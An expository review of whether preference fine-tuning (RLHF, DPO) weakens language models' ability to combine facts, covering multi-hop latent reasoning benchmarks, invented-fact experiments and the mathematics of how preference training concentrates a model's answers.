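# Preference fine-tuning and its effect on compositional generalisation and multi-hop reasoning

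## The claim and the stages of training it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as text predictors. Their developers then train them on examples of good answers, on people's choices between rival answers, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The training on people's choices is called preference fine-tuning.

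One hypothesis is that preference fine-tuning teaches a model fixed pairings of prompt and response, which makes it worse at combining known facts and skills in new ways. The rival view is that the model already had this trouble when it had only been trained to predict text, so the tuning is not to blame. Testing these views requires specifying which stage of training is at issue and what "worse" means.

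### How a chat model is made

Pretraining uses ordinary text, such as web pages, books and code. The model learns to predict the next token at each point in a sentence such as "Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818." Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the result a base model, meaning one that has not yet had instruction or preference tuning. A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question or follow an instruction. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," which is a plausible continuation if the request is read as one item in a list of exercises.

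Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies prompts together with the responses the model should give. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, list some typical pairs. In one of them the prompt asks for a French translation of "practice indeed helps" and the response is "La pratique aide effectivement." Training raises the probability of that exact response. If x is the prompt and y₁ … yₙ are the tokens of the response, the quantity to maximise is

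log Pr(y | x) = Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

and the prompt's own tokens do not count towards the loss. When the prompts are instructions, the usual name is instruction tuning.

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where one answer has been judged better but neither has to be ideal. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt is "What is malaria?", the chosen response quotes a health agency's description of a parasite that mosquitoes spread, and the rejected response is "I don't know what malaria is." *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) describes all such methods as raising the likelihood of preferred completions relative to dispreferred ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then trains the language model to write answers that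 score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Both methods penalise drift from the starting model. Jurafsky and Martin warn that without this penalty, the model would typically forget what it learned in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of human opinion to judge a model's answers. It suits maths and coding problems, as well as General Points, a card game used in the experiments in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025). The model gets four cards and must use each exactly once to make 24. If face cards count as 10 and the hand is K, 10, 4, 4, one solution is (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 4. A program can check this answer without anyone supplying the solution in advance.

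A common algorithm for this stage is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to one problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The right answer therefore scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO then divides these scores by the group's standard deviation, and training makes the right answer more likely. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce, so GRPO needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

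Developers usually run SFT before RLHF (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*). A released "chat" or "instruct" model may therefore have gone through several of these stages, and comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect.

### A question in two hops

Answering the question "In what year did the author of *Frankenstein* die?" requires knowing that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* and that she died in 1851. Each of these facts is a hop, and a question that needs two or more hops is a multi-hop question. Mary Shelley, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity that links the two hops. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) writes this pattern as g(f(x)), where x is *Frankenstein*, f takes a book to its author, and g takes a person to the year of their death. The composition depth is the number of facts or operations to combine,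 which is two in this case.

Asked when the writer of *Frankenstein* died, a model can write out a chain of thought, such as "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*; she died in 1851", before answering. It can also answer "1851" straight away, with any intermediate step happening inside the network, which is called latent reasoning. Post-training (everything after pretraining) changes how models write, so a model that learns to write out steps may get more two-hop questions right with no change in its latent reasoning. A model can also answer correctly by association, without combining facts, if its pretraining text often mentions *Frankenstein* close to 1851.

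Compositional generalisation is the broader ability to handle new combinations of parts that a model learned separately. The Shelley question tests it only if training covered the authorship and the death date but never combined them. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, point out that a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal, so understanding even a two-word phrase can take more than joining the meanings of its words. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, note that people often confuse composition with length generalisation, the ability to handle longer problems. For example, a model might fail a ten-hop question mostly because the question is long.

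The usual measure is the compositionality gap, the share of multi-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers each component question correctly. If a model has never learned when Mary Shelley died, its failure on a multi-hop question that depends on that date does not count towards the gap.

### What a rigid mapping would look like

"Rigid prompt-response mapping" is only a metaphor unless we specify what a model with such a mapping would get wrong. Three fairly natural candidates are that its success would depend on irrelevant differences in wording, that it would reproduce trained patterns where they no longer fit, and that it would fail on new combinations of parts it has mastered.

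Lin and colleagues show clearly that models trained with SFT can fail when their instructions change. They trained models on the card game General Points with face cards always worth 10, and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the moves always named up, down, left and right. Then they changed the instructions. For example, if a king is worth 5, the hand K, 10, 4, 4 needs a different solution, (10 − 5) × 4 + 4. Accuracy on the changed instructions typically rose briefly during training and then collapsed to near zero. The only exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the card game.

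To see what the models were doing instead, Lin and colleagues built fake environments that displayed the new instructions but scored answers by the old rules. In Sokoban, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the card game, success in the fake environments closely tracked success on the original task. The models could still play, but the part of the prompt that had never varied in training no longer affected their answers. The team calls this "a brittle surface mapping between tokens and actions". The models did far better on instructions they had not seen when the training prompts named the moves with random words and varied the card values.

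Pattern copying also occurs in released models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the days add up without a trick. Without extended reasoning, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones.

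All nine models had already finished training, so the result cannot show which stage caused the copying. If anything, the details suggest pretraining, since riddles and their answers are common on the web. Given the first 40% of a riddle, models could complete up to 43% of the set almost word for word, and the better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, distinguish such copying from sensitivity to wording. They use "reasoning rigidity" for cases where a model registers a condition correctly and then overrides it. In one of their puzzles, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, but a reasoning model reinterprets this as temporary infertility and produces the familiar Fibonacci sequence. They measure the effect by computing accuracy only over answers whose opening reasoning correctly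 reflected the altered conditions. On 34 altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49% on this measure, against 59% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, even though QwQ's reasoning reflected the conditions more often (82% against 76%). Each accuracy score has a margin of about seven points, so the gap is suggestive at best. The comparison model, which Jang and colleagues label "Base", is also instruction-tuned, so the result concerns training for long reasoning and does not test the effect of preference tuning.

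A test of whether a model can combine facts in new ways must first check that it knows each fact. For example, researchers can ask the model who wrote *Frankenstein* and when Mary Shelley died. If it answers both correctly but then gets the two-hop question of when the author of *Frankenstein* died wrong, the error counts as a failure to combine the facts. To attribute that failure to preference tuning, researchers must run the same test on the same model just before and just after the preference stage, and the answers to the component questions must stay the same.

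### Who makes the claim, and who makes the opposite one

No published work seems to state the hypothesis outright as a claim about preference tuning. Lin and colleagues' frozen-prompt account comes closest, but it concerns SFT on a single unvarying template. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) similarly describes instruction-tuned models as having gained structured response patterns but with "reduced plasticity for further adaptation", and it also concerns SFT. Pappu, Porter and colleagues note that many studies have examined memorisation in ordinary fine-tuning, but that the effect of RLHF on memorisation is unclear. The preference-tuning version is therefore best treated as an extrapolation from SFT that may or may not hold.

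Xiao and Zhu almost claim the opposite in their textbook. They write that instruction tuning relies on "explicit instruction-response mappings" and that the diversity and quality of the examples limit how far it generalises. They recommend adding preference models afterwards so that language models "can generalize further". Chaudhari and colleagues make a related distinction between SFT, which imitates desirable behaviour, and RLHF, which tries to recover the objective behind that behaviour and then optimises for it.

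This argument has some merit, because in RLHF the model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so there is no single target response to memorise. But Xiao and Zhu are discussing tone, style and subjective quality, which are hard to specify in example answers. They motivate preference tuning but report no experiment on combining facts, and a model could become much better at judging tone without improving on two-hop questions. The reward model is also a weak point. Chaudhari and colleagues stress that, with limited feedback, it assigns inaccurate scores to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

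DPO does train on fixed pairs of responses, but that alone doesn't show that the resulting model will be more rigid than one trained with RLHF. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods arrive at the same model under idealised assumptions, although in practice the two-stage approach, RLHF, tends to do better.

### Destroyed, hidden or never there

Suppose a tuned model knows both Shelley facts and still gives the wrong year. Blaming the tuning could mean three things, each of which predicts different results. The tuning may have destroyed an ability the base model had, hidden an ability that is still in the network, or failed to add one that was never there, which would be a limitation but not damage.

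| Reading | Base model | Tuned model, ordinary prompt | Tuned model, other prompts or many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | Right | Wrong | Still wrong |
| Hidden | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Never there | Wrong, even with many attempts | Wrong | Wrong |

To make such a comparison fair, testers usually show the base model a few worked examples first, because it may otherwise continue a list of questions instead of answering one. Destruction is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires failure under every reasonable prompt, and someone can always propose another. Quick recovery after a little retraining would be evidence against destruction.

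There is at least a candidate mechanism for how training could hide an ability. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* treats a language model as a mixture of policies, or ways of behaving, where further training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports that a substantial share of failures to chain well-known facts came from limits on computation during generation rather than a permanent inability.

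Results from Dhar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may hide an ability to compose without removing it. On a test of whether adding an adjective preserves what a sentence implies, tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 78.0 to 18.0 and Gemma 2 2B's from 78.5 to 29.6. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could still extract the relevant information at a fairly stable rate. The drop is somewhat suspect, though, because three different untuned models scored exactly 78.49, as one would expect if each gave the same answer to every item and that answer was correct for most of them. In that case, tuning changed a default answer that happened to score well, and the models had no ability to compose that tuning could hide. Dhar and colleagues also caution that finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it.

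The "never there" reading fits what Xiao and Zhu call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns mainly in pretraining and that later tuning adds little knowledge. They cite a 65-billion-parameter Llama model that became competitive with far more heavily tuned ones after SFT on just 1,000 examples. This reading can be tested by giving the base model many attempts and checking whether any succeeds, but results from reinforcement learning so far conflict. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), GRPO was applied to a model whose SFT data held only one-step programs, and the resulting model solved at most 1% of two-step tasks in 64 attempts each. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that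 the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. A base model that finds the answer once in several hundred tries could count as having the ability or as lacking it, so the choice of cut-off can decide which reading the results support.

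## Which multi-hop questions released models get wrong

Released chat and instruct models often get a two-hop question wrong even though they can recall both facts behind it. Ofir Press and colleagues measured this in 2022 and named it the compositionality gap. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that Press's team found a significant gap in several models. In later studies, failure rates varied a lot between subjects and test settings, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) treats as a reason to doubt that models chain facts robustly.

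These tests usually require an immediate answer, because a model allowed to write down the bridge entity first only has to answer two easier one-hop questions.

### Right answers without any chaining

A model can close the gap between single-hop and multi-hop accuracy without combining facts. One test question is "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" A model might answer correctly by guessing a well-known label founder, or because it has seen the band and the founder named on the same web page.

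Balesni and colleagues filtered out some of the guesses by also asking shortened versions of each question, which left out either the band or its link to the label. If the model still answered correctly, they dropped the question. They also kept only questions where the model knew both underlying facts. They tested models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen families, drawing 1,500 questions per model from a pool of about 71,500. The models did better when they could write out steps than when they had to answer directly, though the difference may be shrinking as models grow.

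This filter doesn't catch memorised answers. If a sentence on a web page identifies the founder of The Centurians' label, a model could recall it to answer the full question and would still fail both cut-down versions. A stricter test set leaves out every question whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, and every question a model could guess from common answers or partial matches. It excludes possible co-occurrences, not just confirmed ones, because searching an entire pretraining corpus is hard even for people who have access to it.

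On the stricter questions, success depended heavily on the type of bridge entity, the unstated middle step. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when it was a country but 5% when it was a year, as in a question asking who won a certain prize in the year a certain singer was born. Models did far better when they could write out their steps.

A model that could not chain facts would fail on countries too. The difference may arise because ordinary text often describes a country by its capital, currency and head of state, but rarely describes a year such as 1937 by a similar set of facts. If so, the pattern comes from pretraining data. But instruction data probably also mentions countries more often than particular years, so the 80% and 5% figures don't show where the weakness came from.

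### Facts that no web page could have linked

Inventing the facts is the cleanest way to rule out memorised answers. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 trios of two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

The researchers fine-tuned four models on these facts: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For 450 of the trios, the training data included the separate facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without. This was meant to teach the models to chain facts. For the other 243 trios, the training data included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

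All four models recalled the separate facts, and they mostly answered the new two-hop questions correctly when they wrote out their steps. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini here, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. Without written steps, all four performed at chance, even with 20 worked examples in the prompt.

A model that scores at chance could still give the right answer a slightly higher probability than wrong ones, so the team also checked the probabilities that Llama and Qwen gave to the correct cities. Throughout training, these were about the same as the probabilities for cities taken at random from other questions. Two attempts to repair the problem inside the network didn't help either.

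The result changed when the facts appeared together. Llama got some two-hop questions right when each training document contained both facts about a trio. This is fairly weak evidence of chaining, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing lets a model link the two directly and skip Hay. Llama also got some right without fine-tuning, when the prompt listed the trio's facts among those for ten others. This is stronger evidence, because the model had never seen the names together before the prompt.

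The most informative experiment mixed invented facts with real ones. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. They then asked who created Nadia's favourite language, which requires knowing that Martin Odersky created Scala. Because Nadia is invented, no web page could link her to Odersky. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but without writing out any steps it answered only roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

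The model didn't know roughly a third of the real facts, so it could have scored at most around 65% by chaining. Its score of 20% means it correctly answered about three in ten of the questions it had the knowledge to answer. That is unreliable but well above chance, and the model had no shortcut available. Balesni and colleagues call this result definitive evidence that language models can do two-hop latent reasoning. They say they were surprised that one real fact makes such a difference, and they have no good explanation for it.

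Both open models were instruct versions, so they had already gone through post-training, and OpenAI's two models are chat models as well. The experiment then added more supervised fine-tuning.

### How many hops models manage without writing

Newer models do much better on real facts. In a set of questions from January 2026, the answer to one question is used as a number in the next. One asks which element's atomic number equals the number of representatives Colorado has in the US House. The facts are mostly unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have seen the whole chain. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

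| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model tested was at or near chance.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were obtained with a prompt that counted from 1 to 300 after each question, which adds no information but gives the network more tokens over which to compute. Without the counting, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. The Gemini figures are also somewhat uncertain, because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. The tester tried to prevent reasoning by writing the start of the model's reply, and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. If some reasoning went unreported, the scores are too high.

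It is hard to predict which chains a model will get right. Gemini 3 Pro could name the flower of the Nth US state to join the union when N was Pushkin's age at death, but not when N was the atomic number of nickel, which is surely no more obscure. When the questions used better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

Accuracy also depends on whether a model can look up the facts independently or needs one before it can find the next. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that by 2026 language models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. A harder version asks for the element whose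 atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). The model must do the addition before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with the extra counting and 20% without it, while Opus 4.5 never answered correctly.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, separate the difficulty of chaining facts from that of recalling them. They tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. Questions in one set, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", chain up to six Wikidata facts. They removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, and counted a question only if the model knew every fact in it.

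DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models can follow a short chain of facts without writing out intermediate steps, but they have much more trouble when they must recall each fact from memory. They answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly when the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed in with 16 decoy chains. When they had to recall the facts, they got 37–64% of two-hop questions right and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

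Released models often get questions with long chains wrong, even when the prompt contains the facts. At six hops, accuracy was 4–29% with the facts only in the prompt and 2–6% with the facts only in memory. It rose to 36–71% when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory.

Detkov and colleagues also ran a test that requires no world knowledge, and the scores were much lower. The prompt lists the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the model must name a point exactly two steps from a given start. The same three models named a direct neighbour correctly 99–100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Each point has about three neighbours, so roughly nine points lie two steps away. A blind guess would be right about one time in six, so some of these scores are no better than guessing.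 It is a little odd that models with perfect scores on two-hop Wikidata chains do so badly here. One difference is that each Wikidata question has a single path to follow, whereas the network branches at every point and the model has to choose one branch and follow it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do more multi-hop reasoning than any of these models. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, checking that OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Four of the prompts start from a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in that inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The prompts differ in how they identify the city.

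| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, even though all four versions have the same answer and a model that was guessing or reciting should do equally well on each. The drop from 70% to 62% could be noise, since each figure comes from 50 attempts, but the drop to 20% is too large to be noise. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The tests were informal, and Subramani warns that the hop counts in the charts may be off by one.

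*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored 100% on 1,000 chained look-up problems without writing out its reasoning, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The problems had up to ten hops and needed little knowledge. Astra did much worse on puzzles under the same restriction, solving only 31% of sudoku problems and 15% of problems in KenKen, a similar number puzzle.

### When the model can write its steps

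Most of these failures concern latent reasoning, where the model answers without writing out the steps. The invented-fact experiment shows the contrast with step-by-step reasoning most directly, because the same models had learned the same facts in the same training run. They wrote that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing when asked to go step by step, but performed at chance when asked for the city alone.

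By late 2026, released models can combine what they know when they write out their reasoning, so neither preference tuning nor any other post-training has left them unable to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

OpenAI also reports that Astra, a post-trained model, has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Solving such a problem requires combining known results in a new way. Helping is weaker evidence than solving a problem alone, but together with the FrontierMath score it shows that at least some tuned models can compose.

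Post-training could still teach a model to write out its steps while weakening its ability to combine facts without doing so. Success in research mathematics doesn't count against this narrower claim, since models do such work mostly in writing. That success also doesn't show that preference tuning helped, which would take a comparison with a version of Astra that hadn't been preference-tuned.

The invented-fact experiment has a similar limit. The models had already seen 450 trios with the two-hop question worked out in steps, so the form of the answer was familiar and only the combination of names in the test was new. Their success shows that they could fill a familiar pattern with new facts. A model that followed a fairly rigid template, "X is married to Y; Y was born in Z", would pass the test.

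### Why these results leave the cause open

Llama 3 8B Instruct scored at chance when both facts were invented. Pretraining may never have given it a reliable way to chain two recalled facts. Instruction or preference tuning may have weakened an ability that the base model had. Or the researchers' own fine-tuning may have stored the new facts in a form that the model could recite but not reason with. All three explanations remain possible because the experiment did not include a base model.

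*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even pretrained models with 8 billion parameters could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple latent two-hop question, so a tuned model of that size may fail at this for reasons unrelated to tuning.

Comparing released models doesn't solve the problem, because too many things change at once. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4 on the chained questions from January 2026. Damage from post-training could have built up from one version to the next, but Anthropic could also have changed the model's size or pretraining data, and either might affect latent reasoning. The jump in performance from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is similarly ambiguous. Subramani suspects that it comes from Astra's looped design, in which data passes through the same layers more than once, giving the model several chances to retrieve a fact. If that is right,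 the improvement has little to do with how OpenAI tuned the model.

Changing the prompt can also affect scores as much as switching models does. On sums of two recalled facts, like the one about uranium and Euler, Opus 4.5's score rose from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. Its weights were the same, so many of its failures on the plain prompt came from not using an ability it had. Only a test of the base model could show whether tuning made the model worse at plain prompts or the base model needed the repetition just as much.

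A released model's score reflects every stage of its tuning, so even clear evidence that post-training caused the failures would not show that preference tuning did. Separating the stages' effects requires experiments that compare failure rates by training method.

Successes in tuned models are more informative than failures because they limit how much damage the tuning can have done. Llama 3 8B Instruct linked Nadia to Odersky after all of its post-training, so that training cannot have destroyed two-hop latent reasoning entirely, though it may have weakened it. The base model might have answered 40% or 10% of those questions where the instruct version answered 20%, and Balesni and colleagues' results are compatible with either.

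## How preference training changes the spread of a model's answers

The standard preference training objective has an exact solution, which helps narrow down what the training might have done to a model such as Llama 3 8B Instruct. A model that reaches this solution has moved probability between answers it could already give, often very sharply. Whether this makes the model worse at combining facts depends on which answers become more likely.

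### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF needs a way to turn people's choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score, called its reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

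If the rewards are equal, raters split 50–50. If A's reward is higher by 0.405, 60% of raters prefer A. The split depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* points out that real comparisons may not fit this model. For example, most raters could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

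The next stage trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it started. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) the same probability for the starting model, which has usually had SFT. For each prompt, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour differs more, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model could collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

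The solution is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the trained model multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. To see why this is the best possible result, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives

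β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other model can do better than π*.

DPO uses the same rearrangement to skip the reward model. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining term for each answer, β log(π/π₀), is an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more likely. DPO adjusts the language model until these implicit rewards predict the raters' choices, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

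### How a 60% preference becomes 98%

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of raters prefer one of them. The rewards then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With β = 0.1, the trained model's odds are

exp(0.405/0.1) = (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

so the favoured answer appears about 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version for two answers: each one's new probability is proportional to its old probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. They put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means raising people's preferences to the 10th or 100th power.

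| Raters who prefer the answer | Its share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

DPO leads to the same numbers. Doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the rejected one's quadruples the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. With β = 0.1, that is a reward difference of only 0.14, at which DPO's preference model predicts that 53% of raters will prefer the chosen answer. To match a 60% preference, the odds have to rise 58-fold.

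Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, while Rafailov and colleagues credit the same penalty with preserving it. Both are right in a sense, because the penalty rewards the model for keeping its answers varied as well as for staying close to the starting model, but one small β sets the weight of both. Removing the penalty would make the concentration worse. Slocum and colleagues instead give variety its own, larger weight, a method they call soft preference learning.

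These figures describe a model that has fully solved the objective for one prompt. Real training usually passes over the data once or twice, and the same network has to serve every prompt, so training may stop well short of that solution or reach a different one. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers that no rater compared.

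### Which answers gain

Concentration helps when the favoured answer is right. Suppose a model is asked when the author of *Frankenstein* died, and it answers 1818, the year of publication, 99% of the time and 1851, the correct year, 1% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer 1851, the formula with β = 0.1 raises its share to 37%. If 80% prefer it, the model answers 1851 almost every time. If raters can't tell which year is right and choose at random, the shares don't change.

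Preference training can just as easily make the correct answer less likely. If the model starts out giving each year half the time and 60% of raters prefer 1818, the correct answer falls to 1.7%. A user would then need around 40 attempts for an even chance of seeing it. Because the formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a positive number, preference training can't, in theory, reduce that probability to zero or produce an answer that the starting model would never give.

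Slocum and colleagues illustrate the issue with geometry. Suppose 60% of preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A model trained on these preferences might keep trying constructions on a problem that needs coordinates.

To test this, they ran DPO and soft preference learning on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone SFT, then sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems but fell behind on hard ones when the models had many attempts. On the hardest GSM8K problems, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10% with 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result in only 84.

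So less variety hurts performance when a problem is hard and a model can try repeatedly, but not on most problems when it has one attempt. The experiment compares kinds of preference training with each other, so we can't tell from it whether the DPO-trained model solved fewer hard problems than the model it started from.

DPO can also improve a model's reasoning with answers that would make its reasoning worse if it learned to copy them. The RLHF Book slides *from research to practice* describe a Tülu 3 8B model that scored 76.0% on grade-school maths problems after SFT. Researchers paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with worse answers from a 1-billion-parameter one. DPO on these pairs raised the score to 81.5%, while further SFT on the weak models' answers lowered it to 70.3% in one case and 46.4% in another.

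This is fairly strong evidence that DPO does more than teach a model to reproduce the preferred responses in its training data, since the 3-billion-parameter model that wrote those responses scored only 75.7%. The problems require several steps, but models write the steps out, so the result covers chain-of-thought reasoning but not latent reasoning.

### Rankings leave out how much better an answer is

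Preference data might hold back reasoning even if a developer kept answers varied, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives the example of two models that each win on some prompts, including a medical question where a made-up answer could be dangerous. A list of wins and losses doesn't show that this question matters more than the others. The paper proves that no training method using only such rankings can always pick the best available model.

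Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) apply a similar argument to reasoning in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They picture a pretrained model as a set of circuits, each a way of producing answers, and post-training as learning which circuit to use for which prompt. The model can't recognise every prompt well enough to pick the ideal circuit, so it has to use strategies that serve many prompts instead.

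In this example, which is in the style of theirs, a model must use one strategy on three problems. Each number is the value of an answer.

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Use a special trick | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Check each step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Checking each step is worth the most overall, but it never ranks first. Answering directly wins under the Borda count, which gives a strategy two points for first place and one for second. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count when a model can't distinguish between the prompts.

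Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the Borda count. For any pretrained model and any training method that uses only rankings, there is some goal for which the trained model falls far short of the best model obtainable from the same starting point. It falls short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training. To prove this, they sort prompts into groups that are indistinguishable to any model the training could produce, then choose a goal that needs a different circuit for each group.

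This worst-case result guarantees that a bad goal exists, but not that combining facts is one. It also depends on raters never making mistakes, because mistakes carry information. Under the exponential form of the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer the direct answer to the checked one only 52% of the time on problem 1, but the checked one 62% of the time on problem 3. A training method could use this difference to identify checking as the better strategy. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real disagreement is so informative, and show that a slightly different pattern of noise brings the problem back. Even then, adding a small number of numerical scores to the comparisons is enough to limit the damage.

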